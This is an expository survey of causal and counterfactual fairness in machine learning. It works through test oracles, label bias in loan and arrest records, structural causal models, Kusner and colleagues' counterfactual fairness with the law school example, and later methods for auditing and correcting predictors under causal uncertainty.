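# Causal and counterfactual fairness in machine learning, and testing for it without an oracle

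## What a fairness test needs to know, and what an oracle is

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly, and of how to measure unfairness. The decisions mostly rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict something about a new person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. Lenders, courts and employers then act on the prediction. Many fairness measures compare these predictions with what happened. Causal approaches examine whether the prediction would have been different if the person's race or sex, or some part of the system, had been different. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) described their approach as the first explicitly causal one.

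A woman applies to a bank for a loan, a program scores her application, and the bank turns her down. To call this unfair, a tester needs a fact to compare the refusal with. One is whether she would have repaid. If so, the bank made a mistake, but not necessarily a discriminatory one, since the program may be wrong about men just as often. Another is how many women and men the bank approves, but those totals don't show whether it treated her unfairly. A third is what the bank would have decided about this same applicant had she been a man. There is no record of that decision, and there is no record of repayment either, because she never got the loan.

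A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not drive the decision. Y is the true outcome (here, whether she would repay), and Ŷ is the system's prediction for her.

### Three meanings of "oracle"

A test oracle is any means of determining whether a program's output for a given input is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and to confirm this a tester must already know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the correct outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects as unreasonable the assumption that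 each system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users may have different ideas of correct behaviour.

In machine learning, the usual test oracle is a ground-truth label, the outcome recorded as true for a person. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, calls labelled data the most natural oracle for any software. The tester attaches the right answer to each input and counts any output that disagrees with it as a failure. Terragni worries mainly about the cost of labelling, since a thorough test of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) can take millions of inputs. Fairness testers also worry that the label itself may be wrong.

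In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020) use "oracle" to mean a judge of fairness. The judge is given a classifier, which is a rule that accepts some people and rejects others, and a context, such as a causal model of how the data arose, and accepts or rejects the pair. They wanted such a judge because formal definitions are easy to game. A blatantly unfair classifier can pass the counterfactual definition if it is paired with a contrived model, such as a home-loan model that uses zip code in place of race, but a domain expert would reject that pair. They prove that one can recover every classifier the judge considers fair by questioning the judge, although the procedure is inefficient and works only for contexts of bounded size. They also study a weaker judge, who has a sense of which people belong together but may not know how to treat them. This judge may fail to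 tell a classifier from its exact reverse, which rejects everyone the original accepted.

A fairness oracle is a hypothetical judge of the bank's whole way of deciding, whereas a label would show whether the refused woman was a good risk. The oracle could therefore find the bank's method fair even if its decision about her was wrong.

### Two group measures on one table

The statistical parity difference is the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions:

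P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man)

The equal opportunity difference is the same gap among people whose true outcome is favourable:

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 1)

Suppose a bank has 200 applicants, and suppose for the moment that somebody knows which of them would repay.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Would repay and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
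| Men | 100 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

The bank approves 50% of the women and 70% of the men, so the statistical parity difference is −0.20. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 45 of 60 women and 60 of 80 men, which is 75% of each group, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. Anyone with a list of decisions can compute the statistical parity difference, but computing the equal opportunity difference also requires the two columns about repayment.

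Those columns could be wrong. If 15 of the refused women whom the table counts as bad risks would in fact have repaid, then 75 women would repay, of whom the bank approved 45, and the equal opportunity difference drops from zero to −0.15. The statistical parity difference doesn't change, because the decisions are the same. Wrong labels also do damage during training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones. The resulting models had much worse equal opportunity gaps, and the effect was considerably larger than that of having fewer people from the group in the data.

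A real bank has less information than the table, since it observes repayment only for the people it approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that an equal opportunity difference computed on approved applicants alone is always zero. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the approval rate among good borrowers is 100% for both groups, no matter whom the bank refused. One fix is to predict the missing repayments with another model, but the measured gap then also reflects that model's errors about refused applicants. Nobody can observe those errors directly, and Valdrighi and colleagues can only bound them using people the bank accepted earlier.

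Statistical parity avoids all this because it does not use repayment, so it cannot distinguish a bank that undervalues women from one whose female applicants are, on average, less able to repay.

### Arrests and offences

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, define label bias as measurement error in the outcome of interest. Their main example is criminal justice, where many American courts use programs called risk assessment instruments to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. But the records only show whether the police arrested the person again.

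Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, including 200 offenders. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but arrest only a quarter of those in the second, so the records show 100 arrests in one and 50 in the other. A program that predicted exactly those arrests would make no errors against the labels, but it would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous even though people in both offend at the same rate. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a label of zero means only that nobody has caught the person, not that they have never committed a crime. Equalising error rates against such labels does not remove the distortion.

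Something similar happened when the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed real drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the algorithm of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur (The Markup, 2021). Its predictions would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even though survey data showed similar drug use across races.

Biased labels can also lead a tester to choose the worse of two models. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated people whose arrests depended both on their behaviour and on how heavily police patrolled their area. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up that record there. A model that uses neighbourhood correctly predicts more future arrests for this person, but anyone who reads its output as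 a forecast of behaviour will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend. In the simulation, adding neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it made predictions of offending worse when neighbourhood was only weakly linked to behaviour.

The size of the distortion in practice is harder to measure, because nobody has a register of undetected crime. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated it for four instruments in current use. They compared Black and White people in Harris County, Texas, with similar arrest records and found that risk scores were 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher for the Black group. They then used national surveys of drug use and crime victims to estimate offences that had led to no arrest, and added simulated offences to each person's record. When they compared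 people whose expanded records were similar, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. The larger figures assume that national arrest rates apply to one county, so they are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its exact size.

The direction of the bias in arrest labels can also vary. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied violent incidents known to the police in 16 American states. They found that arrest rates were generally higher for White offenders for assault and robbery, and similar across groups for murder and rape. A tester therefore cannot correct arrest labels by assuming that they always overstate offending by the same group.

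Accurate labels can also reflect an injustice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates two reasons why women in a bank's data might repay less often than men. Women may be less able to repay because they earn less, or the records may misstate their creditworthiness because men got easier conditions. Better record-keeping would fix only the second problem. The repayment figures look the same in both cases, so a tester needs to know how they came about to tell the two apart.

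### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is an account of that kind: a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors, written U. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, set out a three-variable model of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than for women. Let A be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, D be 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities, and Ŷ be 1 if the university admits the applicant. Each applicant has two background factors, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. U_D stands for inclination towards science and U_Y for the impression left at interview, and in both cases a low number favours a 1. With coefficients that reproduce the 14 points, the equations are:

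D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + 0.2A, otherwise 0

Ŷ = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0·A + 0.7D, otherwise 0

Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, regardless of gender.

An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing the equation that normally determines it. Under do(A = 1), every applicant chooses a department as men do, and the university admits 59% of them. Under do(A = 0), it admits 45%.

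A counterfactual concerns one individual, with her background factors held fixed. Kusner and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps. The first, abduction, works back from the evidence to the background factors. For example, if a woman applied to an arts department, her U_D must be at least 0.5. The second step, action, sets A to 1, and the third, prediction, runs the equations again. As a man, she would have applied to science if her U_D were below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.4 given that it is at least 0.5. Her overall chance of admission as a man would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%, compared with 10% in the actual world. Counterfactual fairness requires the two distributions to be the same, so it fails here even though the admission equation gives gender no weight.

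The same equations divide the gap into direct and indirect effects. The direct effect runs straight from A to the decision. Changing A in the admission equation while keeping the department the same shows that this effect is zero here. The indirect effect runs through variables that A affects, in this case the choice of department, and it accounts for all 14 points. Whether that amounts to discrimination is a moral and legal question. Plečko and Bareinboim remark that the university might be blameless while society is at fault for steering women away from certain departments.

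Spurious effects come from common causes, which lie causally before A, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out. The Berkeley model has no spurious effects, but *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example that does. A program decides which teachers to fire, and critics suspect that it is biased against those who start the year with weak classes. Here A is the starting level of the class, and the wealth of the neighbourhood influences both that level and the firing. The observed firing rate is 5.8% for teachers of weak and strong classes alike, so the statistical parity difference is zero. But the program would fire 13% of teachers if an intervention gave them all weak classes, and 4.4% if it gave them all strong ones. The firing rate for teachers with weak classes is especially high in rich neighbourhoods, but few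 teachers there have such classes, and a spurious effect in the opposite direction cancels the causal one.

These calculations used equations rather than ground-truth labels, and the analyst needs some basis for those equations. The 14-point gap alone would be equally consistent with a university that favours men directly and has no gender difference in choice of department. Admission records broken down by department could rule that out. Still, Plečko and Bareinboim stress that observed data alone almost never determine the counterfactual quantities, so the analyst must add assumptions about what causes what.

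### Changing a person, an input or a component

"Had A been different" can refer to a change in a true feature of a person or object, or to a change in the input given to an algorithm. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The two normally match, but a tester can change an input without changing the world. To interpret the result, the tester needs only one piece of causal knowledge, that inputs cause outputs.

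An input swap changes the gender on an application form and leaves every other entry the same. For the woman who applied to an arts department, the swap leaves her chance of admission at 10%, because the admission equation ignores gender. If her gender were changed in the world, so that she chose a subject under the pressures that men face, her chance would be 38% according to the model. A tester can run the swap on a computer as often as they like, but can only calculate the effect of changing her gender in the world, and the answer is only as good as the model.

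A test can also change the system and leave the person and the form as they are. A bank might remove the stage of its software that fills in missing incomes, run the same applications again and compare the decisions. In a structural causal model that includes the software, this is also an intervention, because it replaces one equation with another. If the decisions differ, the stage affects them. To judge whether the stage matters for fairness, the bank would also need to compare how removing it affects women and men.

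Mughal and Bilal suggest asking, for any oracle, what one would point to in order to defend its verdict. For the refused loan, one tester might point to repayment records, another to a causal model, and a third to the expectation that two forms differing only in gender should get the same output. None of them knows the right answer, so the question for each test design is what it uses instead.

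## The theory of counterfactual fairness and how a predictor is built on it

Kusner and colleagues meant counterfactual fairness mainly as a guide for building new predictors, rather than for checking an existing rule as in the Berkeley example. Their main example is a law school that wants to predict applicants' first-year grades. The school knows each applicant's race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Discrimination may already have affected the GPA and LSAT score, so leaving race and sex out of the formula does not remove its influence.

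### The definition

Let X stand for everything on a person's record apart from the protected attribute A. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every group a,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. Ŷ_A←a′(U) is the person's prediction in the counterfactual world where A is a′. On the left A keeps its real value, so that side describes the actual prediction.

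On both sides, the condition after the bar is what the school knows about the applicant in the actual world, which is used to infer her background factors. For a Black applicant with a GPA of 3.2, the right-hand side describes what would have happened to her had she been white, with whatever GPA she would then have had, rather than what happens to white applicants with a GPA of 3.2.

Comparing two people with the same score can give a different answer from comparing one person with herself in the other group. Suppose an exam score equals ability, minus 10 points for members of a disadvantaged group. Two people score 60, but the one from the disadvantaged group has an ability of 70 and the other has an ability of 60. A predictor that reports ability gives them 70 and 60, so a tester who compares people with equal scores will conclude that group membership matters. But if the first person had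 belonged to the other group, she would have scored 70 on the exam, and her ability and prediction would both still have been 70. Kusner and colleagues use an example of this form to show why they compare a person with herself.

They also reject comparing averages, because a system can give the same average prediction under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) while treating half the population much worse because of their group and the other half much better. Another possible criterion is the probability that the decision would have been different, also conditional on the decision the person received. They consider this useful for examining an existing process, but a designer has no decisions to condition on before the system exists.

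The definition requires nothing about accuracy. A predictor that gives everybody the same score passes.

### One applicant, worked by hand

In an additive-error model, each result is the sum of a part that depends on the protected attribute and a personal error term. The following version has invented coefficients and leaves out sex. A is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one:

GPA = 3.3 − 0.3A + ε_G

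LSAT = 156 − 8A + ε_L

The background factors are the error terms ε_G and ε_L, which are independent of race and measure how far a person's GPA and LSAT score are above or below what the model expects for their group. Suppose a Black applicant has a GPA of 3.2 and an LSAT score of 152.

Abduction recovers her error terms. Under the model, her expected GPA is 3.0 and her expected LSAT score is 148, so ε_G = 0.2 and ε_L = 4. The action step sets A to 0. The prediction step reruns the equations with the same error terms, which gives a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 160.

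Now suppose the school predicts first-year grades, on a scale where 0 is average, with the rule

Ŷ = 0.3 × GPA + 0.05 × LSAT − 8.6

The applicant's actual prediction is −0.04, and as a white applicant she would have received 0.45. The rule is unfair to her, although race does not appear in it. A rule that uses the error terms instead,

Ŷ = 0.3 × ε_G + 0.05 × ε_L

gives her 0.26 in both worlds. But the school has to know her race to calculate the error terms, so here the fair rule uses race and the unfair one does not. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an invented insurer that prices policies by the colour of the car.

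### Non-descendants of the protected attribute

A descendant of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Most later methods build on this lemma.

The reason is that no input to the equation for such a variable W can be A or a descendant of A, because W would then be a descendant too. The same is true of the inputs to those inputs, and so on back to the background factors. An intervention on A therefore leaves every equation that produces W unchanged, so for any given values of the background factors, W is the same under A ← a and A ← a′. Both sides of the definition use the same distribution for those factors, which comes from abduction, so the distribution of W is also the same on both sides. This also holds for several such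 variables together, and for any function of them.

Nothing in the model causes the background factors, so they are non-descendants of race, and the rule based on error terms meets the condition. The condition is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary. A predictor may still use GPA and LSAT scores, which are descendants of race, if it combines them with race in a way that cancels the effect of race, as subtracting the group's expected score does.

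Oddly, the lemma lets a predictor use a mother's race freely if it is a cause of her child's race, because it is then not a descendant of the child's race. Kusner and colleagues answer that the list of protected attributes was incomplete, and that it should normally include the causes of anything on it.

### Three levels of assumption

How much a designer has to assume depends on where the non-descendants of A come from. At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that A does not affect. The designer needs to know roughly the causal order of the variables, but not the equations relating them. In many problems, few or no recorded variables qualify.

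At Level 2, the designer assumes that a hidden variable, such as knowledge, partly determines the recorded results and is independent of A. The designer then uses each person's record to infer a distribution of plausible values for that variable. At Level 3, the designer assumes a fully deterministic model, such as the additive one above, and can calculate the error terms exactly from the record. Level 3 keeps the most information about the person but requires the strongest assumptions.

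Kusner and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called FairLearning, which takes a dataset and a causal model as inputs. For each person in the training data, it draws several values of U from the model's distribution given that person's x and a. It replaces the person's row with one row for each draw, all with the same recorded outcome y. It then chooses the parameters θ of a function g_θ to minimise the total error between y and g_θ(U, x*), where x* contains the recorded non-descendants of A. For a new applicant, it draws values of U given her record and averages the resulting predictions.

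### The law school experiment

The data came from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Kusner and colleagues trained predictors of the first-year average on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. They believed that race and sex affected GPA, LSAT scores and first-year averages, so a Level 1 predictor had no features it could use.

Their Level 2 model has one hidden variable, knowledge (K), with a standard normal distribution. GPA follows the equation

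GPA ~ Normal(b + w₁K + w₂·race + w₃·sex, σ)

and the first-year average has a similar one. The LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution, which is a standard model for counts, and the logarithm of its mean is a weighted sum of the same three causes. Their Level 3 model is additive. They predicted GPA and LSAT scores from race and sex, took what was left over as the error terms, and used those to predict the first-year average.

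| Predictor | What it uses | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Error terms of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a prediction error. The fair predictors' RMSEs are about 5% and 6% higher than that of the Full predictor, which uses all the features. The errors are measured against recorded first-year averages, which the researchers considered biased, so some of the Full predictor's advantage may come from predicting the bias.

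They then checked the two ordinary predictors for fairness. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, estimated its weights from the data, and used it to generate students twice, once with their observed race and sex and once with a different race or sex. If a predictor is fair, its predictions should have the same distribution in both cases. The Full predictor failed for every change except a change of sex. The Unaware predictor showed a similar pattern but came closer to passing. Sex made little difference because its estimated effects were small. The weights on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and those on LSAT scores were 1.1 for both.

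The counterfactual students in this check came from the same model that defined Fair K, so Fair K would have passed automatically. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that researchers usually evaluate causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions, to see how the methods behave with limited data. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't show whether a real student's results would have changed as the model assumes.

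### Where the labels enter

The definition does not mention Y, so a tester with a causal model can check a predictor without knowing how any student did.

Training needs ground-truth labels. Many functions of U are counterfactually fair, including useless ones, and FairLearning picks the one that best matches the recorded first-year averages. Those averages also help fit the Level 2 model, since knowledge is one of their causes. A new applicant has no first-year average yet, so the school must estimate her background factors from the rest of her record.

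If the causal model is right, biased labels do less harm here than in ordinary training. Suppose law schools mark every Black student down by the same amount. The error terms contain no information about race, so a predictor built on them cannot reproduce that penalty. Kusner and colleagues describe this removal of historical bias as a by-product of the method. Faults in the labels that are unrelated to race can still affect the predictor. If first-year exams reward fast typing, the predictor will favour whatever part of the error terms correlates with fast typing.

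Even perfect labels would not show whether a program is counterfactually fair. If a program correctly predicted the defaults of women who earn less because of prejudice, some of those women would have received a different prediction as men, so the program would not be counterfactually fair. The causal model therefore replaces the test oracle, because the tester compares the program's actual prediction with a counterfactual one from that model.

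### Two models that no data can separate

Data can contradict some causal models. The additive model above implies that LSAT scores have the same spread among Black and white applicants, and a tester can check whether they do. But Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same data even if researchers could intervene on every variable. They regard any part of a model that such tests cannot settle as conjecture, open to revision.

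The LSAT equation shows how much can depend on that part. Suppose the error term is symmetric, so that +4 is as common as −4, and compare two models:

Model 1: LSAT = 156 + ε_L for white applicants, 148 + ε_L for Black applicants

Model 2: LSAT = 156 + ε_L for white applicants, 148 − ε_L for Black applicants

Both models imply the same distribution of scores in each group, and they would still do so if an experiment could assign race at random. But the applicant who scored 152 has an error term of +4 in Model 1 and −4 in Model 2. Had she been white, she would have scored 160 under Model 1 and 152 under Model 2. A rule that uses only the LSAT score is therefore unfair to her under Model 1 and fair under Model 2.

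*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that an analyst can relabel a hidden background factor in any reversible way, and rewrite the equation to match, without changing the distribution of outcomes. Average effects also stay the same, because randomised trials can in principle measure them, but statements about individuals can change. *CAFE* (2026) traces the uncertainty about an individual's counterfactual to three sources: which variables cause which, the form of the equations, and the person's own background factors. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, adds that some causal assumptions could not be tested by collecting data of any kind.

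Few people would believe Model 2, because it implies that the Black applicants with the highest scores would have had the lowest scores as white applicants. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, rule out such reversals by assuming that a higher background factor always means a higher result, whichever group the person belongs to. People then keep their rank, so someone at the 60th percentile of her own group would also have been at the 60th percentile of the other. This assumption is weaker than additive errors, because it lets the gap between the groups differ from one percentile to the next.

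Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to software that makes a series of decisions about the same person. Their motivating case is a 12-week programme to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers, in which software chose each week between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so such software might underestimate their pain and rarely assign them a counsellor. The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of every other group, and trains the software on all of these values together. It is natural to assume that a patient's pain report would keep the same rank in another group, but no data could confirm this for an individual patient.

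### Several rival models at once

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows that when experts disagree about the causal model, requiring exact fairness under all of their models is too strict. In the example above, Model 1 requires the same prediction for a Black applicant with 152 points and a white applicant with 160. Model 2 requires the same prediction for that Black applicant and a white applicant with 152. A predictor that satisfies both must therefore give the two white applicants the same prediction, although one scored 8 points more. Each further model adds more requirements of this kind, and in the limit only a constant predictor meets them all.

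They therefore allow a tolerance, τ. A predictor is approximately fair if a person's actual and counterfactual predictions differ by no more than τ. For models that give only a probability distribution over counterfactuals, this has to hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To train such a predictor, they minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum over all models of the average excess unfairness)

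where a person's excess unfairness is the amount by which the difference between the two predictions exceeds τ, or zero if it does not. A larger λ gives more weight to fairness. The first term compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so labels enter here just as they do in FairLearning.

Russell and colleagues tried this on the law school data, with Level 2 and Level 3 as the competing models. For each tolerance, they chose the smallest λ that met the requirement for 95% of students in both models. Prediction error rose steadily as they tightened the tolerance. They also used court records from Broward County, Florida, which include defendants' scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The two causal models for this data differed in whether a person's criminal record directly affects the COMPAS score. Even under strict settings, the predictors were clearly more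 accurate than a constant prediction, and with looser tolerances they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained predictor.

Russell and colleagues advise against the simpler approach of building one fair predictor for each causal model and averaging their outputs, because the average could be quite unfair according to any or all of the models, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

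An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of fully specified models and asked where the list would come from. The objection is a good one, because if every model on the list contains the same mistake, such as leaving out an effect of race on study time, agreement between them provides no protection against it.

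### Partly known causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect but does not specify the equations that relate them. Causal discovery algorithms learn the graph from data, but they can usually recover only part of it. Suppose a dataset has three variables, P, Q and R, and P and R are unrelated among people with the same value of Q. The data then fit a chain from P through Q to R, the reverse chain, and a graph in which Q causes both P and R. R is a descendant of P only in the first graph.

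In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort variables by whether they descend from A. Definite descendants do so in every graph that fits the data and the available background knowledge, definite non-descendants do so in none, and possible descendants do so in some but not all. Their procedure sorts the variables efficiently, without listing all the graphs. Their strict predictor, Fair, uses only the definite non-descendants. A looser one, FairRelax, also uses the possible descendants, at the risk of some unfairness.

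They tested Fair and FairRelax on simulated data, where the true graph is known. With ten variables, an ordinary predictor that omitted the protected attribute changed its output by 0.200 on average between the actual and counterfactual worlds, and its RMSE was 0.637. For FairRelax, these figures were 0.023 and 1.031. Fair's output did not change between the two worlds, and its RMSE was 1.137, compared with 1.065 for a predictor that used all the true non-descendants. The fairness requirement therefore raised the error much more than not knowing the graph did.

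If we know that nothing else in the dataset can cause A, every other variable is either a definite descendant of A or a definite non-descendant. In the three-variable example, if P is sex, only the chain from P to Q to R remains. Zuo and colleagues applied this to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary school pupils. In the learned graph, sex affected weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. A predictor that left out only sex had an RMSE of 3.482 and a measured unfairness of 0.250. Leaving out these four variables as well raised the RMSE to 3.509 and reduced the measured unfairness to zero. The zero was guaranteed, since the counterfactual pupils came from the same graph that was used to choose which variables to leave out.

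The approach works at Level 1, so it would not help the law school if race and sex affect everything on an applicant's record. It also assumes that the dataset has no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) audit existing predictors when the causal graph is uncertain, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They resample the data many times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect all the graphs that fit. For each graph, they fit equations, calculate everyone's counterfactual record and count how many decisions change, which gives a range of results instead of one.

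In a simulation with a binary protected attribute and two other variables, they measured the share of a logistic regression classifier's unfavourable decisions that would become favourable if the protected attribute changed. With no background knowledge, the average was 21% (95% interval 0 to 60%). When they specified that the protected attribute comes before the other two variables, it rose to 58% (50% to 67%). When they instead ruled out any direct effect of the protected attribute on the first variable, it fell to 0.4% (0 to 7%). The data and the classifier were the same each time. The narrow intervals are conditional on the auditor's assumption, so they are not evidence that it is correct.

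The audit of the Broward County records specified only that race, age and sex do not cause one another and that they come before criminal history and the current charge. It tested a logistic regression trained without race as an input. Of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend, it estimated that 39% would have received the opposite prediction had they been white, with an interval from 37% to 42%. Few people would dispute that race comes before criminal history, so this audit is more persuasive than one based on a single hand-drawn graph. It still assumes linear equations and no hidden common causes.

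### Adjusting a predictor that already exists

Recent methods often start from an ordinary predictor and correct its output. In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) average a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighting each by the size of its group. The school's first rule gave the Black applicant −0.04, and would have given her 0.45 if she were white. If a fifth of applicants are Black, her new prediction is 0.2 × (−0.04) + 0.8 × 0.45, or about 0.35. She would have received the same prediction had she been white, so it is counterfactually fair.

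They prove that if the original predictor is the best possible one, no counterfactually fair predictor can be more accurate than this average. The proof assumes that the background factors are independent of A and that a person's group and record determine them exactly. The remaining accuracy loss depends on how much A affects the true outcome among people with the same background factors. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a related method that averages internal representations of the actual and counterfactual records before making a prediction. The paper also extends the fairness requirement from single predictions to prediction sets, which list several plausible outcomes.

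Any such average requires an estimate of the counterfactual record. Zhou and colleagues show that the remaining unfairness is at most the error in that estimate multiplied by the predictor's sensitivity to its inputs. The output of the school's rule changes by 0.05 for each LSAT point, so if the estimated counterfactual score is off by 2 points, the unfairness is at most 0.1. But nobody can observe the error in a counterfactual score. If the school relies on Model 1 and Model 2 is true, the estimate for the applicant with 152 points is off by 8 points.

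*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) corrects predictions by rank. The method sorts students into bands of similar estimated ability and, within each band, ranks each student's prediction against those of others in the same racial group. A Black student at the 70th percentile then receives the weighted average of the 70th-percentile predictions for Black and white students in that band. This step needs no labels, but it does need a large sample. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of people, so halving it takes about eight times as many.

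Their definition differs slightly from the original. It holds a student's ability fixed but redraws the other influences on the results, such as a noisy neighbour who disturbs the student's homework. Counterfactual fairness then means that students of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions in each group.

Generali Lince and colleagues reanalyzed the law school data for Black and white students. With ability estimated by the original Level 2 method, their correction raised the RMSE by 5% and reduced unfairness to about 1% of its initial level. Fair K raised the RMSE by 9% and left almost no unfairness. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the correction left 20% of the initial unfairness and Fair K left 40%. In each case they measured unfairness using the same estimate of ability, so the figures do not show whether either estimate captures ability. They acknowledge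 that if the estimate is mixed up with race, bias can persist even though the statistics look right.

### Learning from synthetic worlds

Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, removed the need for the user to supply a causal model. They created about 1.5 million artificial causal models. From each one, they generated a dataset in which a protected attribute influenced the outcome, then cut the arrows leading out of that attribute and generated the outcomes again. They trained a neural network to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. The user supplies a real dataset and identifies the protected attribute, and the network returns predictions meant to be free of its influence.

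*CAFE* uses similar training to predict individual counterfactuals. It returns a distribution over possible answers for each person, which is reasonable because even unlimited data may be consistent with several answers.

The researchers write the equations that generate FairPFN's artificial training data, so they know the fair outcome exactly and can use it as a label. Real datasets have no such label, so the network has to rely on their resemblance to its training examples. Robertson and colleagues argue that averaging over many possible explanations lowers the risk of certifying an unfair system because of one wrong causal graph. But the artificial data also depend on assumptions, for instance that the protected attribute has two values and no causes. A critic can object to a particular arrow in a graph that a user has drawn, but FairPFN's assumptions are spread across 1.5 million random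 models, which makes them much harder to dispute one by one.

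## What counterfactual fairness implies for group statistics and accuracy

Nobody can observe the same applicant in two racial groups. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to a group statistic, a tester could check it by comparing predictions across groups, without a causal model. The obvious candidate is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, that means a statistical parity difference of zero.

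### The case for equivalence

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that each criterion leads to the other.

A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if background factors are independent of race. For each Black applicant's record, the actual prediction has the same distribution as the one she would have received had she been white, so the two distributions are also the same when averaged across all Black applicants. Because background factors are independent of race, Black applicants would have had the same mix of records as white applicants had they been white. Their counterfactual predictions therefore have the same distribution as white applicants' actual predictions, and so do their own actual predictions.

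Testers can therefore refute counterfactual fairness by finding any gap between the groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for the Berkeley example, provided the model has no confounding. Under that assumption, the 14-point gap in admission rates is enough to reject counterfactual fairness, even if every department treats women and men alike.

To argue in the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They treat its output as a latent variable, u, and define a new predictor that returns u. Since u has the same distribution in every group, it is independent of race, as a background factor should be. The new predictor uses only u, not race, so it is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that this works only because they can choose the causal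 model, and that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is given.

They also tried two simple corrections on the law school data, which convert a student's standing within their own group into the same standing in the whole population. Both satisfied parity and were slightly more accurate than the Level 2 method, with RMSEs of about 0.92 against 0.94. But the corrections ranked 40 Black men from the data in a very different order than Level 2 did. They asked how two methods could both be fair and disagree so much about individuals. One answer is that demographic parity does not constrain which members of a group get the high predictions.

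Some later work treats the equivalence as settled. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites it as a reason why counterfactual fairness cannot detect discrimination through proxies.

### Parity without counterfactual fairness

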